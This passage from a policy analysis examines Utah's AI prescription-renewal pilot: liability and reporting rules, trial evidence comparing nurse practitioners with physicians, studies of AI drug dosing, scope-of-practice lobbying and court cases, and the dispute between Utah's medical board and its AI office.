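| All | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |
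| 40% | $2 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| 10% | $500,000 | $2 million | No |

Most people injured by negligent care never sue, and a patient whose drug was renewed when it should have been stopped may not realise that anything went wrong. The last row is therefore probably the most realistic. If a court had enforced Doctronic's old $200 cap, preventing the ten injuries would have saved the company about $2,000. Insurers could strengthen the incentive by charging more for a poor safety record, but they have few claims on which to base a price.

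Losing market access is probably the stronger threat at present. Doctronic needs the state's approval to begin each new phase, and a serious failure in Utah would hurt its chances elsewhere. According to the National Law Review, the Utah statute also allows intermediate penalties, because a mitigation agreement can include restitution to users and civil fines. Doctronic's contract includes neither. If the company breaks its obligations, the office can ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan isn't good enough. A fine for each late or missing safety report would be easier to impose than shutting down a service that patients rely on.

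Prosecutors can still charge individual executives who knowingly run a dangerous service. But an engineer who introduces a fault through an honest mistake in an update can't be punished by losing her licence, because her job doesn't require one.

### Stopping every copy at once

The best reply is that an AI system needs less deterrence because it is much easier to stop. Disciplining a professional takes time partly because a licence is a form of property, and its holder has a right to a fair process before the state takes it away. Under Utah's law, a company has no property right in taking part in the programme. The state can end an agreement for any reason, and every copy of the system then loses its authority to renew prescriptions. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce refused the medical board's request to suspend Doctronic but stressed that it could modify or cancel the pilot.

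That power is useful only once somebody knows about the fault. The acne pilot must report severe adverse events, critical system failures and data breaches within 24 hours, whereas Doctronic reports monthly, and only the harm that it becomes aware of. If a fault caused five bad renewals a day, about five more people would receive one between the company learning of the problem and the state hearing about it under a 24-hour rule. Under a monthly rule it could be 150, unless the company acted on its own.

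The company may also learn of the harm late or not at all. The man on apixaban would go to an emergency room for internal bleeding, and the staff there would have no particular reason to contact Doctronic. His original doctor might not know that an AI system had renewed the drug.

Switching off the software would not recover tablets already dispensed. If the same fault had run for three months and each patient had received a 90-day supply, as many as 450 people could still have the wrong drug at home. A company with good logs could identify all of them within hours and contact them, which would be much harder for a clinic searching one nurse's charts. Patients with safe prescriptions would need another way to renew them while the software was off, and Utah's rule allowing pharmacists to give an emergency refill would cover many of them for up to a month.

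Pharmacists could provide the earliest warning. In a letter about the Utah pilot, the American College of Physicians calls for reporting of near misses as well as actual harm, and a pharmacist's refusal is a near miss that someone has already noticed. If pharmacists caught two of the five bad renewals each day, each pharmacist would probably see a single odd case, because the two patients would use different pharmacies, but the company would receive both calls. Doctronic's contract does not use pharmacists' escalations as a benchmark until phase two. Utah could require a report of every refusal, with the reason, within a day of the call.

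## Patient outcomes and prescribing errors compared with physicians

Pharmacists' refusals and lawsuits expose individual prescribing mistakes. To learn whether non-physicians make more of them than physicians do, researchers have to compare the two groups' results with similar patients. The studies of states that ended supervision instead compared places and years, so they can't separate how well nurse practitioners prescribe from the benefit of having more clinicians nearby.

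### The New York trial

Researchers at Columbia University randomly assigned 1,316 patients to a nurse practitioner or a physician for primary care after they visited an emergency room or urgent care centre at Columbia Presbyterian Medical Center in New York. According to Keegan's *Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners*, the trial ran from August 1995 to October 1997, and the researchers interviewed patients after six months and tracked the care they used over a year. The nurse practitioners could prescribe and had hospital privileges, and *Medical Economics* reports that they had the same productivity requirements as the physicians.

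Mundinger, Kane and Lenz reported in *JAMA* in 2000 that, after six months, patients with diabetes or asthma were doing equally well under nurse practitioners and physicians. Patients with high blood pressure had slightly lower diastolic readings (the lower of the two numbers) under nurse practitioners. The two groups used about the same amount of care. Patients rated physicians higher on one of four measures of satisfaction, 4.2 to 4.1 out of 5.

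The American Medical Association objected that the patients were a narrow group, mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women on Medicaid, according to California Healthline's *JAMA*. In an editorial in the same issue, the internist Harold Sox called the evidence that the two professions are interchangeable "far from convincing", as FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000) reports.

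Another weakness of the trial is its small number of prescribers. *Systematic review of whether nurse practitioners working in primary care can provide equivalent care to doctors* lists seven nurse practitioners and 17 doctors. If one nurse practitioner in 20 were dangerous, a random seven would include no dangerous ones about 70% of the time. Enrolling more patients with the same seven would not change that probability.

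### Two Cochrane reviews

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has covered this question twice. *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 randomised trials, six in Britain and only three in the United States. The trials covered urgent complaints, ongoing care for physical illness and follow-up of chronic conditions such as diabetes, but not mental illness.

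In the eight trials that recorded deaths, with 36,529 patients, 6.3 per 1,000 patients died under doctors' care and about 4.8 per 1,000 under nurses' care. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 fewer deaths per 1,000 with nurses to 0.2 more, so nurses may have made no difference, and the reviewers rate this evidence as low certainty. They are more confident that nurses controlled blood pressure slightly better, held longer consultations and had slightly more satisfied patients. Nurses and doctors wrote about the same number of prescriptions.

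Many of these nurses could ask a doctor for advice, and in several trials their level of training was unclear. The review is good evidence that trained nurses who can consult a doctor give primary care about as good as a doctor's, but weaker evidence about nurse practitioners working alone.

The second review, published by Weeks and colleagues in 2016, deals with prescribing itself. *Prescribing roles for health professionals other than doctors*, Cochrane's summary of the review, covers 46 studies with 37,337 participants. Nurses prescribed in 26 of the studies and pharmacists in 20. After a year, patients of the non-physicians had systolic blood pressure 5.3 points lower than patients under usual care, and their glycated haemoglobin, which reflects blood sugar over the previous few months, was 0.62 points lower. Weeks and colleagues found no eligible studies of any other profession, so psychologists,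 optometrists and physician assistants have no comparable body of trials. Among prescribing psychologists, the Pentagon's ten graduates remain an unusually well-examined group.

A five-point drop in blood pressure is large enough to matter, but it probably doesn't mean that pharmacists choose drugs better than doctors. In most of these studies, prescribing was one part of a larger programme, and the comparison group got ordinary care. A pharmacist who sees a patient every month and adjusts the dose each time can get better results than a doctor who sees the patient twice a year, even if the doctor is better at choosing drugs.

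In most studies that reported drug use, the non-physicians also prescribed more drugs, used a wider variety and raised doses more. That would explain much of the improvement, but would also be expected to cause more side effects. The evidence is weakest on adverse events. Their numbers appeared similar in the two groups, but many studies reported them selectively or barely at all. The pooled result counts a fall in blood pressure from 150 to 130 as a success even if the patient later faints and breaks a hip.

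### Why the trials say little about rare harms

Like the Pentagon's project, the New York trial was too small to detect rare harms. If serious prescribing errors injured one patient in 1,000 under physicians and two in 1,000 under nurse practitioners, we would expect 1.6 injuries among the 806 patients in the trial's nurse practitioner group, with a 20% chance of none.

Pooling trials makes rare harms easier to detect, but by less than the total number of patients suggests. If nurses' errors killed one extra patient in 10,000, the death rate in Laurant and colleagues' review would rise by less than 2%. The review's confidence interval runs from 43% fewer deaths with nurses to 3% more, which is too wide to reveal an increase that small.

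Most of the early trials also followed patients for a year or less, and some drug harms, such as kidney damage from a painkiller, can take longer to appear. The patients were mostly stable, and both careful and careless prescribers will renew a treatment that already works. Their decisions differ when a patient's condition changes, for instance when someone on a blood thinner develops an ulcer, and this rarely happens in a short trial of stable patients.

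### A million emergency visits

A much larger comparison became possible in December 2016, when the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, let its nurse practitioners work without physician supervision in every state. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2026) compared 156 nurse practitioners with 1,348 physicians, using 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VHA emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

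In the raw records, nurse practitioners' patients left sooner, cost less and returned to hospital less often than physicians' patients. But they were healthier to begin with, because staff tended to give sicker patients to physicians. A fair comparison needs something close to random assignment.

Chan and Chen compared patients who came to the same emergency department in the same year and month, on the same day of the week and at the same hour, but on days with different numbers of nurse practitioners on duty. Patients are more likely to see a nurse practitioner on days when more are working. Departments set their schedules months ahead, so the number on duty doesn't depend on who falls ill that day.

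The calculation divides the change in the outcome by the change in the share of patients treated by nurse practitioners. Suppose that on days with an extra nurse practitioner, 20 patients in every 100 move from a physician to a nurse practitioner, and the total bill for all 100 rises by $1,320. If the other 80 get the same care either way, the 20 who moved must account for the whole increase, or $66 each.

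| | Physicians' patients | Nurse practitioners' patients | Estimated effect of seeing a nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the department | 175 minutes | 120 minutes | 18 minutes longer |
| Cost of emergency care | $978 | $813 | $66 higher |
| Preventable hospital stay within 30 days | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.25 points higher |

Preventable admissions, by the standard definition used here, are admissions, after the patient has gone home, for conditions that good outpatient care can usually control. An increase of 0.25 percentage points is about one extra admission for every 400 patients, or 20% above the average rate. There was no significant difference in deaths, but the interval runs from 3.4 fewer to 1.1 more per 1,000 patients, so it doesn't rule out a difference that would matter.

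The method fails if an extra nurse practitioner on the rota changes care in some other way, for example by interrupting the physicians with questions. Chan and Chen tested this with patients who arrived between 5 and 8 a.m., before nurse practitioners usually started, and were still there when the nurse practitioners' shift began. Those patients fared the same whether or not a nurse practitioner came on shift. The patients, physicians and nurse practitioners were also similar on days with different numbers of nurse practitioners, and the estimates barely changed when the researchers adjusted for 256 different combinations of patient characteristics. This is far better evidence about emergency care than the earlier trials, none of which was large enough to study preventable admissions in this way.

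The result applies only to patients who might have seen either kind of clinician. These patients were healthier than average, because the sickest patients went to physicians regardless of the staffing schedule.

Chan and Chen also estimate that the VHA would spend an extra $197 million a year on care if it gave a quarter of its emergency cases to nurse practitioners instead of physicians. The interval around this estimate is wide, from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million. Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as physicians, so the net cost would be $129 million, assuming one nurse practitioner can replace one physician. If the VHA gave them the least complex quarter of cases, the net cost would fall to $29 million.

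### What the nurse practitioners did differently

The nurse practitioners asked specialists for advice more often, by 2.6 percentage points, and ordered more CT scans and X-rays. These are sensible steps when a clinician is less sure of the answer, and they resemble what the Pentagon's evaluators praised in the prescribing psychologists, but they take time and cost money.

Their prescribing followed the same logic. The share of patients they gave opioids was 1.8 percentage points lower, a fifth below the average rate. The share of patients with respiratory, urinary or genital infections they gave antibiotics was 4 points higher. An unnecessary opioid can start an addiction, while withholding one usually means some more pain. With antibiotics, withholding is the worse mistake, because a missed infection can kill. An unsure prescriber who wants to avoid the worse mistake will therefore prescribe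 fewer opioids and more antibiotics.

The nurse practitioners did both, but had no better results on either. Their patients developed opioid use disorder about as often as the physicians' patients and came back with infections more often. A prescriber can give more antibiotics and still miss more infections. Suppose 50 of 100 patients need an antibiotic. One prescriber treats 60 patients, including 48 of the 50. Another treats 64, including 46 of the 50. The second writes more prescriptions and leaves twice as many infections untreated. A regulator who judged antibiotic prescribing only by its volume would conclude that the second prescriber was too quick to treat, but would miss the additional untreated infections.

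Among the most severe 5% of cases, nurse practitioners admitted patients to hospital more often than physicians did, by 26 points, and these patients later had fewer preventable admissions, by three points. In the less complex groups, nurse practitioners used little extra time or money, but their patients had more preventable admissions. The gap on this measure of harm was larger for the simpler patients, so the usual summary that the professions differ little on simple cases is right about time and money but not about preventable admissions. A likely explanation is that a cautious clinician admits patients who look sick, but may miss problems in patients who look fine and send them home.

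The gap in time spent between nurse practitioners and physicians was roughly half as large among those who had seen about 110 more cases of the same diagnosis. The gap in preventable admissions did not shrink with experience, either with the specific diagnosis or with cases in general. In these emergency departments, experience mainly narrowed the gap in speed and cost, whereas states that require thousands of supervised hours assume that it closes the gap that matters for safety.

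### The nursing side's reply

Nursing organisations criticised the study when it first appeared as a working paper in October 2022. Brooks (2023) collected their objections in *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. Wesley Davis, president of the American Academy of Emergency Nurse Practitioners, said that the study had not been peer-reviewed, that it used a small sample from one work setting, and that its own unadjusted data contradicted it. AANP said that a study of 156 nurse practitioners cannot represent all nurse practitioners in emergency departments. The Emergency Nurses Association (ENA, 2022) expressed concern about the methodology and said that nurses with advanced training play a critical role on emergency teams.

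The objection about peer review no longer applies, because the *American Economic Review* published the paper in August 2026. The objection about unadjusted data was mistaken, since the raw figures reflect which patients each group received. Criticism of the sample is fairer, although Brooks's article greatly understates its size by placing the whole study in a single emergency department. Chan and Chen also ran the analysis on 110 departments with 491 nurse practitioners and got similar results. But all of those nurse practitioners work for the VHA, and the emergency patients in the main sample were 91% men and about 62 years old on average.

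A better objection concerns training. The Cato Institute points out that the VHA does not require emergency certification, and that most of its emergency nurse practitioners trained in family medicine. A family nurse practitioner treating a possible heart attack is working outside the field she trained in, while most emergency physicians are working within theirs. This could explain some of the gap, and it would be a reason to match a prescriber's authority to her specialty, as New York does. But the VHA's staffing is normal, so the study is still relevant to other hospitals. In a survey that Cato cites, 78% of nurse practitioners in emergency care had family certification.

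The older literature also supports AANP's position. In a letter to Bloomberg News, AANP (2024) cites more than 50 studies showing that nurse practitioners give high-quality care. Many of them concern primary care, where Chan says his findings may not hold. In an interview with the American Medical Association (Smith, *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*), he calls the older randomised studies small and underpowered, and adds that most were outside emergency care. Chan and Chen name one good recent exception, a 2025 study by Currie and Zhang, which suggested that nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the VHA's primary care clinics may do no worse than physicians. But nearly all of its data came from the period before December 2016, when the rules still largely required physician oversight.

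Both sets of results may be right, because the settings differ in how sick the patients are and in whether a physician oversees the work. Jesse Pines, an emergency physician, raises the second difference in The Skeptics Guide to Emergency Medicine's *SGEM#528* (2026). His employer, US Acute Care Solutions, staffs emergency departments and runs them under physicians, with protocols and quality checks for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. His team's studies there found no differences in length of stay, admissions or return visits, though the company saves money by employing nurse practitioners and so has an interest in that result. Oversight may explain why there was a gap in the system that didn't require it and none in the system that actively provided it, but the two systems differ in many other ways. Chan says he would like to see research on whether supervision or decision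 support narrows the gap.

Even in the VHA, nurse practitioners' independence had limits, since the departments must have at least one physician on duty at all times, whom a worried nurse practitioner could always consult.

### Drugs that older patients should avoid

The largest direct comparison of ordinary prescribing covers drugs that are usually a bad idea for older people. The American Geriatrics Society lists these drugs in its Beers Criteria, which include many sedatives because older people who take them fall more often. Huynh and colleagues counted how often primary care prescribers ordered listed drugs for Medicare patients aged 65 or over. Their sample included 23,669 nurse practitioners, 50,060 physicians and about 760 million prescriptions from 2013 to 2019, according to I.M. Matters' *NPs, physicians appear equally likely to prescribe potentially inappropriate medications to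 seniors* (2023).

A study reported in Physician's Weekly (2023) found 1.66 potentially inappropriate prescriptions per 100 from nurse practitioners and 1.68 from physicians, after adjusting for differences in patients, setting and experience.

This study has no equivalent of the VHA's rota, so unmeasured differences between the patients could hide a real gap. The Beers Criteria are also a coarse measure, because a listed drug can be right for a particular patient and an unlisted one can be wrong, for instance at a dose the patient's kidneys can't handle. Huynh and colleagues measured whether prescribers avoid drugs with well-known risks, and the two professions did equally well. Ahn's survey, by contrast, found only limited evidence that nurse practitioners followed antibiotic guidelines, and the VHA results on infections are consistent with that. Nurse practitioners may do as well as physicians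 when a list identifies the drugs to avoid and less well when the choice depends on the diagnosis, but these few studies differ too much to settle that.

Nurse practitioners also vary more than the averages show. HealthDay's *Nurse Practitioners No More Likely Than Doctors to Prescribe Inappropriately* (2023) reports that they were overrepresented among clinicians with both the highest and the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. Lozada and colleagues similarly found nurse practitioners overrepresented among heavy opioid prescribers.

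### Differences within a profession

Chan and Chen also estimated how much individual clinicians differ from their own colleagues. They used the rota again, this time to calculate how each clinician's presence on duty affected total spending per patient, including emergency care, hospital admissions and preventable stays. They counted lower spending as higher productivity.

On average, a nurse practitioner's patients cost about 7% more than a physician's. The standard deviation in spending within each profession is about three times that gap, at 21% among physicians and 22% among nurse practitioners. If a department picked one nurse practitioner and one physician at random, the nurse practitioner would cost less 38% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

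This is the most useful finding in the literature for anyone writing licensing law, but the measure is imperfect. It makes a physician who admits a patient on good grounds look unproductive, and it misses wrong drugs that don't lead to a hospital stay within 30 days. The actual variation in prescribing safety could therefore be larger or smaller than measured. Huynh also found nearly equal averages and wide variation among individuals, which makes it more likely that the pattern is general.

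Physicians still do better on average, even though clinicians in each profession vary widely. A patient who knows only the titles of two emergency clinicians should therefore choose the physician, and a legislature that can only write rules for whole professions is in a similar position. Chan fairly calls a professional title a "coarse signal of productivity".

The spread in performance among clinicians shows how much a state could gain by assessing them individually. Age, sex, a doctoral degree and an American medical education did not predict which clinicians did well. Within each profession, departments did not pay the better clinicians more or assign them sicker patients. Pay and patients did differ sharply between the professions, with physicians earning about twice as much.

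Medical boards also license on credentials and rarely look at results until somebody complains. States could extend their searches for heavy opioid prescribers to other drugs and to hospital records. This would probably protect more people than arguing over which profession to trust, although figures for individual clinicians are noisy, and one with few patients could look dangerous by chance.

Unlike individual clinicians, copies of one AI product don't differ from each other, so performance would vary between products, possibly widely. A good result for one company's system would be weak evidence about another's, which may use a different model, ask different questions and have access to different records.

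### AI decisions about drugs

The closest AI counterpart to the Cochrane studies is a 2023 insulin trial by Nayak and colleagues, which Emanuel and colleagues cite in arguing against mandatory review. Patients who used a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin dose reached the right dose weeks sooner than patients under ordinary care.

The result resembles the pharmacists' success with blood pressure and probably has a similar cause. Under ordinary care, the dose changes when clinic staff find time to adjust it, whereas an assistant that checks in every day can adjust it every few days. This benefits patients, and the benefit comes more from frequent contact than from unusual judgement.

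Insulin is also unusually well suited to delegated dose adjustment. The patient measures his blood sugar at home, so an assistant gets data within days on whether the last change worked. Renewal services get no such feedback. A man taking lisinopril can feel the same while his potassium rises, and the system that renewed the drug gets no information from him until his next request. The insulin trial is therefore better evidence for letting AI adjust a few drugs whose effects can be measured quickly and reliably than for letting it renew 190 drugs without such measurements. This weakens the case for Utah's order of approval, which starts with unchanged renewals because they seem safer.

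Faster dosing is also dangerous because too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to cause a seizure or death. A study of a modest number of patients over a few weeks will not show how often that happens, for the same reason that the New York trial could not have shown a doubling of rare injuries.

More recent work is closer to real practice but still does not measure patient outcomes. The study of 461 online visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite relied on judges' ratings, which do not measure what happens to patients who take the prescribed drugs. Utah's published figures are agreement rates, which have the same limitation, and they include no comparison with patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

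A randomised trial could make a proper comparison, but it would have to be large. In the VHA study, about 1.25% of emergency department patients had a preventable hospital stay within 30 days. A trial would need about 34,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 1.5%, the gap that Chan and Chen found. A trial of routine drug renewals would need more, because people renewing these drugs go into hospital less often than people who have just left an emergency department. Utah's early review phases cover hundreds of cases, far fewer than such a trial would need.

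A service could run a simple trial by randomly assigning half of eligible requests to its AI system and half to the patients' own clinics, then following both groups through hospital and death records for a year. Patients would have to agree, and some would drop out when they learned they had been assigned to their clinic. Researchers would still compare the groups as first assigned so that dropouts didn't distort the result.

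Comparing outcomes also requires access to hospital records. Chan and Chen could answer their question because the VHA runs both the emergency departments and the hospitals, and they could link its files to death records. A renewal company may never learn that a patient, such as the man on apixaban, went to hospital, and it doesn't pay the hospital bill. Chan says that fee-for-service hospitals have little reason to study what their staffing costs society, since an insurer pays them again when a patient comes back. A company selling renewals has even less reason, so the state would have to obtain the hospital data itself or make access to it a condition of the agreement.

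Research on human and AI prescribers almost never measures failures to stop a drug that should have been stopped. Prescription counts don't reveal these failures, the Beers Criteria identify them only for listed drugs, and a reviewer who sees the same file as the prescriber will tend to miss them too. A pharmacist could count them by phoning a random sample of patients a month after each renewal, reviewing everything they take, and requesting a blood test where the drug requires one.

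## Disputes between professions over prescribing

Researchers can compare prescribers, but legislators and licensing boards decide who may prescribe. Both rely heavily on advice from the professions, whose members know the work best and also earn their living from it.

### Who gains and who loses

When a state ends mandatory supervision, nurse practitioners no longer have to pay physicians for collaborative agreements and can open clinics more easily. Physicians can lose those fees and may face new competitors nearby. The earnings that Kleiner and colleagues measured fit this pattern.

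Other groups have mixed interests. A physician who owns a practice and employs nurse practitioners can profit from their work under either law. Medicare pays a nurse practitioner 85% of the physician's fee for the same service, but the practice can often bill the full fee if a physician directly supervises her. On a $100 service, direct supervision earns the practice an extra $15. Hospitals usually gain from looser rules because they employ both professions and can fill more shifts with the lower-paid one.

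Physicians' concerns about safety are hard to separate from their concerns about income because both lead them to oppose bills that expand nurse practitioners' prescribing authority. A physician who thinks nurse practitioners miss dangerous illnesses and one who fears losing patients to them will both testify against such a bill and cite the same studies. Many physicians are probably sincere in both concerns.

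Physicians and nurses reversed positions in 1988, when the American Medical Association (AMA) responded to a nursing shortage by proposing a new hospital worker, the registered care technologist, who would do bedside work after much shorter training than a nurse's. Nursing organisations objected that patients would be less safe, and the AMA gave up the idea within about two years. Each profession had emphasised training when someone with less of it wanted to do its work. Either could have been right about the risk, so a legislature still has to look at the evidence.

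### The two campaigns

The AMA mainly argues that physicians have more clinical training, which it puts at 12,000 to 16,000 hours, compared with the 500 to 750 that nurse practitioner programmes have required. It also argues that independent nurse practitioners tend to settle where physicians already work, so wider authority does little for rural patients. On cost, it cites the Hattiesburg Clinic in Mississippi, which reported in 2022 that patients assigned to nurse practitioners and physician assistants cost Medicare about $43 a month more than physicians' patients. That study appeared in the state medical association's journal and compared patients at one organisation without random assignment.

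Chan and Chen's results from veterans' emergency departments now give the AMA better evidence than the Hattiesburg results do. The AMA's argument about training hours is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out the years many nurse practitioners spent as nurses, and nobody has shown how many hours of training safe prescribing requires. Its argument about access is hard to reconcile with Alexander and Schnell's finding that independent prescribing reduced deaths most where psychiatrists were scarce.

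Nursing organisations answer that patients in many places cannot get an appointment with a physician, that decades of studies show comparable results for nurses and physicians in primary care, and that mandatory agreements charge nurses for supervision they may not receive. In 2010 the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the federal government, recommended that nurses practise to the full extent of their education. The report remains their most useful endorsement because it did not come from a nursing association.

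Both sides lobby. Since the mid-2000s the AMA has run the Scope of Practice Partnership, a coalition of more than 100 national, state and specialty medical societies. The partnership has given more than $3 million in grants since 2007 to state societies opposing bills that would expand other professions' authority. That is modest for a national campaign, but state societies also get training statistics, maps and model testimony that they could not easily produce themselves.

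In a 2017 paper in the *Southern Economic Journal*, Benjamin McMichael, then an economist at Vanderbilt University, tested whether political spending influences state laws on nurse practitioners and physician assistants. States were more likely to keep restrictive laws where physicians' groups spent more, and more likely to loosen them where hospitals' groups spent more. The hospital result is more informative about the role of financial interest, because hospitals are also responsible for patients' safety but gain financially from looser rules.

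The paper does not prove that political spending affects which laws pass, because groups spend more when a bill has a real chance of passing, and legislators who already agree with a group attract its donations. The timing of spending could hide some of the physicians' influence, since they would spend most in the states where they were closest to losing.

Federal funding now favours wider authority. The Rural Health Transformation Program will distribute $50 billion to states over five years from 2026, and it already awards points for their scope-of-practice laws. Half the money is shared equally, and the other half depends on a score in which scope of practice counts for less than 2%. The scored half is $5 billion a year, so the scope points affect less than $100 million a year nationwide, or about $2 million for an average state. A state that earns points by promising a new law may lose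 money if it misses the deadline. The sum is unlikely to change a determined opponent's mind, but it gives a bill's sponsor one more argument in a close vote.

### The Federal Trade Commission's paper

In March 2014, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law, published *Competition and the Regulation of Advanced Practice Nurses*. They mainly argued that requiring nurses to have a signed agreement with a physician lets physicians control a competitor's entry to the market. A physician can refuse to sign, or charge for signing, whether or not the nurse is competent. With fewer providers, patients may pay more or wait longer.

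The staff accepted that some restrictions protect patients. They advised legislators to ask whether a real safety problem exists, whether the rule would fix it, and whether a less restrictive rule would work as well. They added that nurses and physicians work together without being legally required to, so a state can value teamwork without requiring a contract.

Those questions are still useful, though the answers have changed somewhat since 2014. The staff relied on other people's reviews of clinical quality, including the Institute of Medicine's, and wrote long before Chan and Chen's results. Under their approach, whoever wants a restriction must also justify it. That was reasonable for nurse practitioners, who had treated patients for nearly 50 years. An AI system with a few hundred reviewed cases has a much smaller record, so it is fairer to make its developer first show that a restriction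 is unnecessary.

### Two court decisions

Missouri's medical board once threatened to prosecute two nurses for practising medicine without a licence and five physicians for helping them. The nurses worked at family-planning clinics in the state's rural southeast, where they gave pelvic and breast examinations, tested for infection and supplied contraceptives, including pills and intrauterine devices, under written protocols signed by the physicians. The nurses and physicians sued, and lost at trial.

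In *Sermchief v. Gonzales* (1983), the Missouri Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The court relied on the wording of the state's 1975 nursing law, which had dropped an earlier requirement that physicians directly supervise nurses and described nursing with an open-ended list of tasks. The judges inferred that legislators wanted to expand what nurses could do. They declined to draw a general line between medicine and nursing, and decided only whether these acts fell within the new law.

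The ruling encouraged nurses elsewhere to rely on broadly worded statutes, and it stopped a board dominated by one profession from using threats to narrow another's work. But a legislature can rewrite a statute that a court has interpreted broadly. In 1993 Missouri passed a law governing collaborative practice, with written agreements between physicians and nurses, and AANP still classifies the state as restricted.

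The second case concerned North Carolina's dental board, which had eight members: six practising dentists elected by other dentists, one hygienist and one consumer. When salons and mall kiosks began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and little about injuries. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters on official paper telling the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, and many did.

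In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the board was not exempt from antitrust law. The FTC had charged the board with suppressing competition, and the board had argued that it was exempt as a state agency. The Court held that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not work in the same market. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the board was plainly part of the state and that courts would struggle to decide how many practitioners amount to control.

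The ruling still allows states to fill boards with practitioners, and most do. Some states added outside review of the boards' rules instead of changing their membership. In 2017, for instance, Mississippi set up a commission of its governor, attorney general and secretary of state to review new rules from such boards.

A prescribing case soon tested the ruling. In 2015 the Texas Medical Board adopted a rule that would generally have required a physician to see a new patient in person before prescribing. Teladoc, which sells consultations by phone and video, sued. A federal judge blocked the rule. He later refused to dismiss the case because he found that the state did not supervise the board enough. The legislature removed the in-person requirement in 2017, and Teladoc dropped its suit. A medical board that tried on its own to shut out an AI prescribing service would risk a similar suit.

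### Utah's medical board and the AI office

Utah's medical board could not block Doctronic. The board advises the Division of Professional Licensing, whose head had signed the agreement. Board members learned about the pilot after the service had gone live.

Zach Boyd, director of Utah's AI office, attended the state medical board's March 2026 meeting. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that members expressed frustration and that several worried about a company refilling prescriptions without seeing the patient.

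On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter recommending immediate suspension of the state's AI prescription-renewal project. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this may stay on a poor treatment for years. They also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to have clinicians review such projects first.

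The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the division's director, wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes, and that the state had no interest in any company's profits. They noted that state law requires a board to produce such letters in public meetings, and they invited the board's members to review the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and recommend specialists.

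The Utah Medical Board corrected the procedural fault on 21 May by voting unanimously to ratify the letter, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The two public members, Rachel MacKay and Grant Madsen, then explained why they had not signed it, but the minutes do not record their reasons.

The board has nine physicians, three physician assistants and two public members. Eleven of the 12 clinicians signed the letter and neither public member did. If the three non-signers had been chosen at random, they would have included both public members only about 3% of the time. But two explanations fit this split equally well. The clinicians may have seen a threat to their profession, or a danger that the public members lacked the training to notice.

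The income motive is weaker here than it was for North Carolina's dentists. Insurers generally pay a doctor nothing for approving a refill, so many doctors would be glad to be rid of the task. But doctors are paid when a refused refill leads to an appointment, so a service that renews drugs without one could reduce their visits. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that earns nothing from appointments, wrote to Boyd in May to support the board's call for suspension.

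The letter compares the AI system with a physician who reassesses the patient at each renewal, but the AI office pointed out in its May memorandum that many renewals get less attention than that. The board's chair, Alan Smith, made a better argument at the May meeting when he said that the system's judgement depends on what patients tell it and that patients leave things out. Physicians reviewing the pilot later asked for laboratory results for much the same reason. The complaint about consultation was also fair. A review by outside clinicians is useful, but the body that advises on medical licences doesn't learn from it what the state is about to license by another route.

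On 18 June, representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) told the board that their guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and does not yet cover autonomous use (Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026)). James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the state had started working out how to do this without first asking whether it should. Members discussed whether a working group should include people from outside the medical board, and one suggested that the AI office work with local universities.

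An unsigned set of slides, *AI in Clinical Medicine*, describes a multidisciplinary group that would review each AI system's proposed scope and evidence of competence, then make recommendations to the medical board. By 17 September, the Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) included an update from an AI working group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes this as the board's own group, which meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals. This gives the board regular input on proposals, but it still has no vote on them.

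The state treated the next prescribing company, Nolla Health, differently. Nolla says it worked with the medical board before launching its acne service, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Consulting the board first probably takes a company a few weeks. Doctronic launched without doing so, which drew the state into months of public argument, although the pilot kept running throughout.

### The same dispute in other states

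Sherman (2026), in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, reports that Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted waiver schemes covering AI in health care by June, and that seven more states had bills pending. Brad Sherman, a lawyer at the Federation of State Medical Boards speaking for himself, said the question in each state with such a scheme is who acts as gatekeeper. His review of public minutes found that only 24 of 63 medical boards had put AI on their agenda since 2023.

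Hooper Lundy & Bookman expects similar friction between agencies in Arizona, Delaware and Texas (*Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). In a 30 July letter published by Public Citizen, 11 organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to press every state's medical board to oppose AI prescription renewals until someone has reviewed their legality and safety.

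### What the medical societies want

The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, wrote to Smith on 25 June. Its main argument is that agreement between the system and its reviewers does not by itself show that unsupervised use is safe. The College wants independent, peer-reviewed studies in varied patient groups to check whether the system misses important problems, wrongly refuses renewals or does worse for underserved patients. It urges the board to oppose renewals without prior physician review until such evidence exists.

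This letter is the strongest in the dispute because it describes evidence that could change its signatories' minds. It doesn't specify a sufficient error rate or study size, however, so the College could always ask for more evidence. It also gives automation bias as a reason for AI to support doctors and never replace them, but that bias weakens the physician review the College wants to keep.

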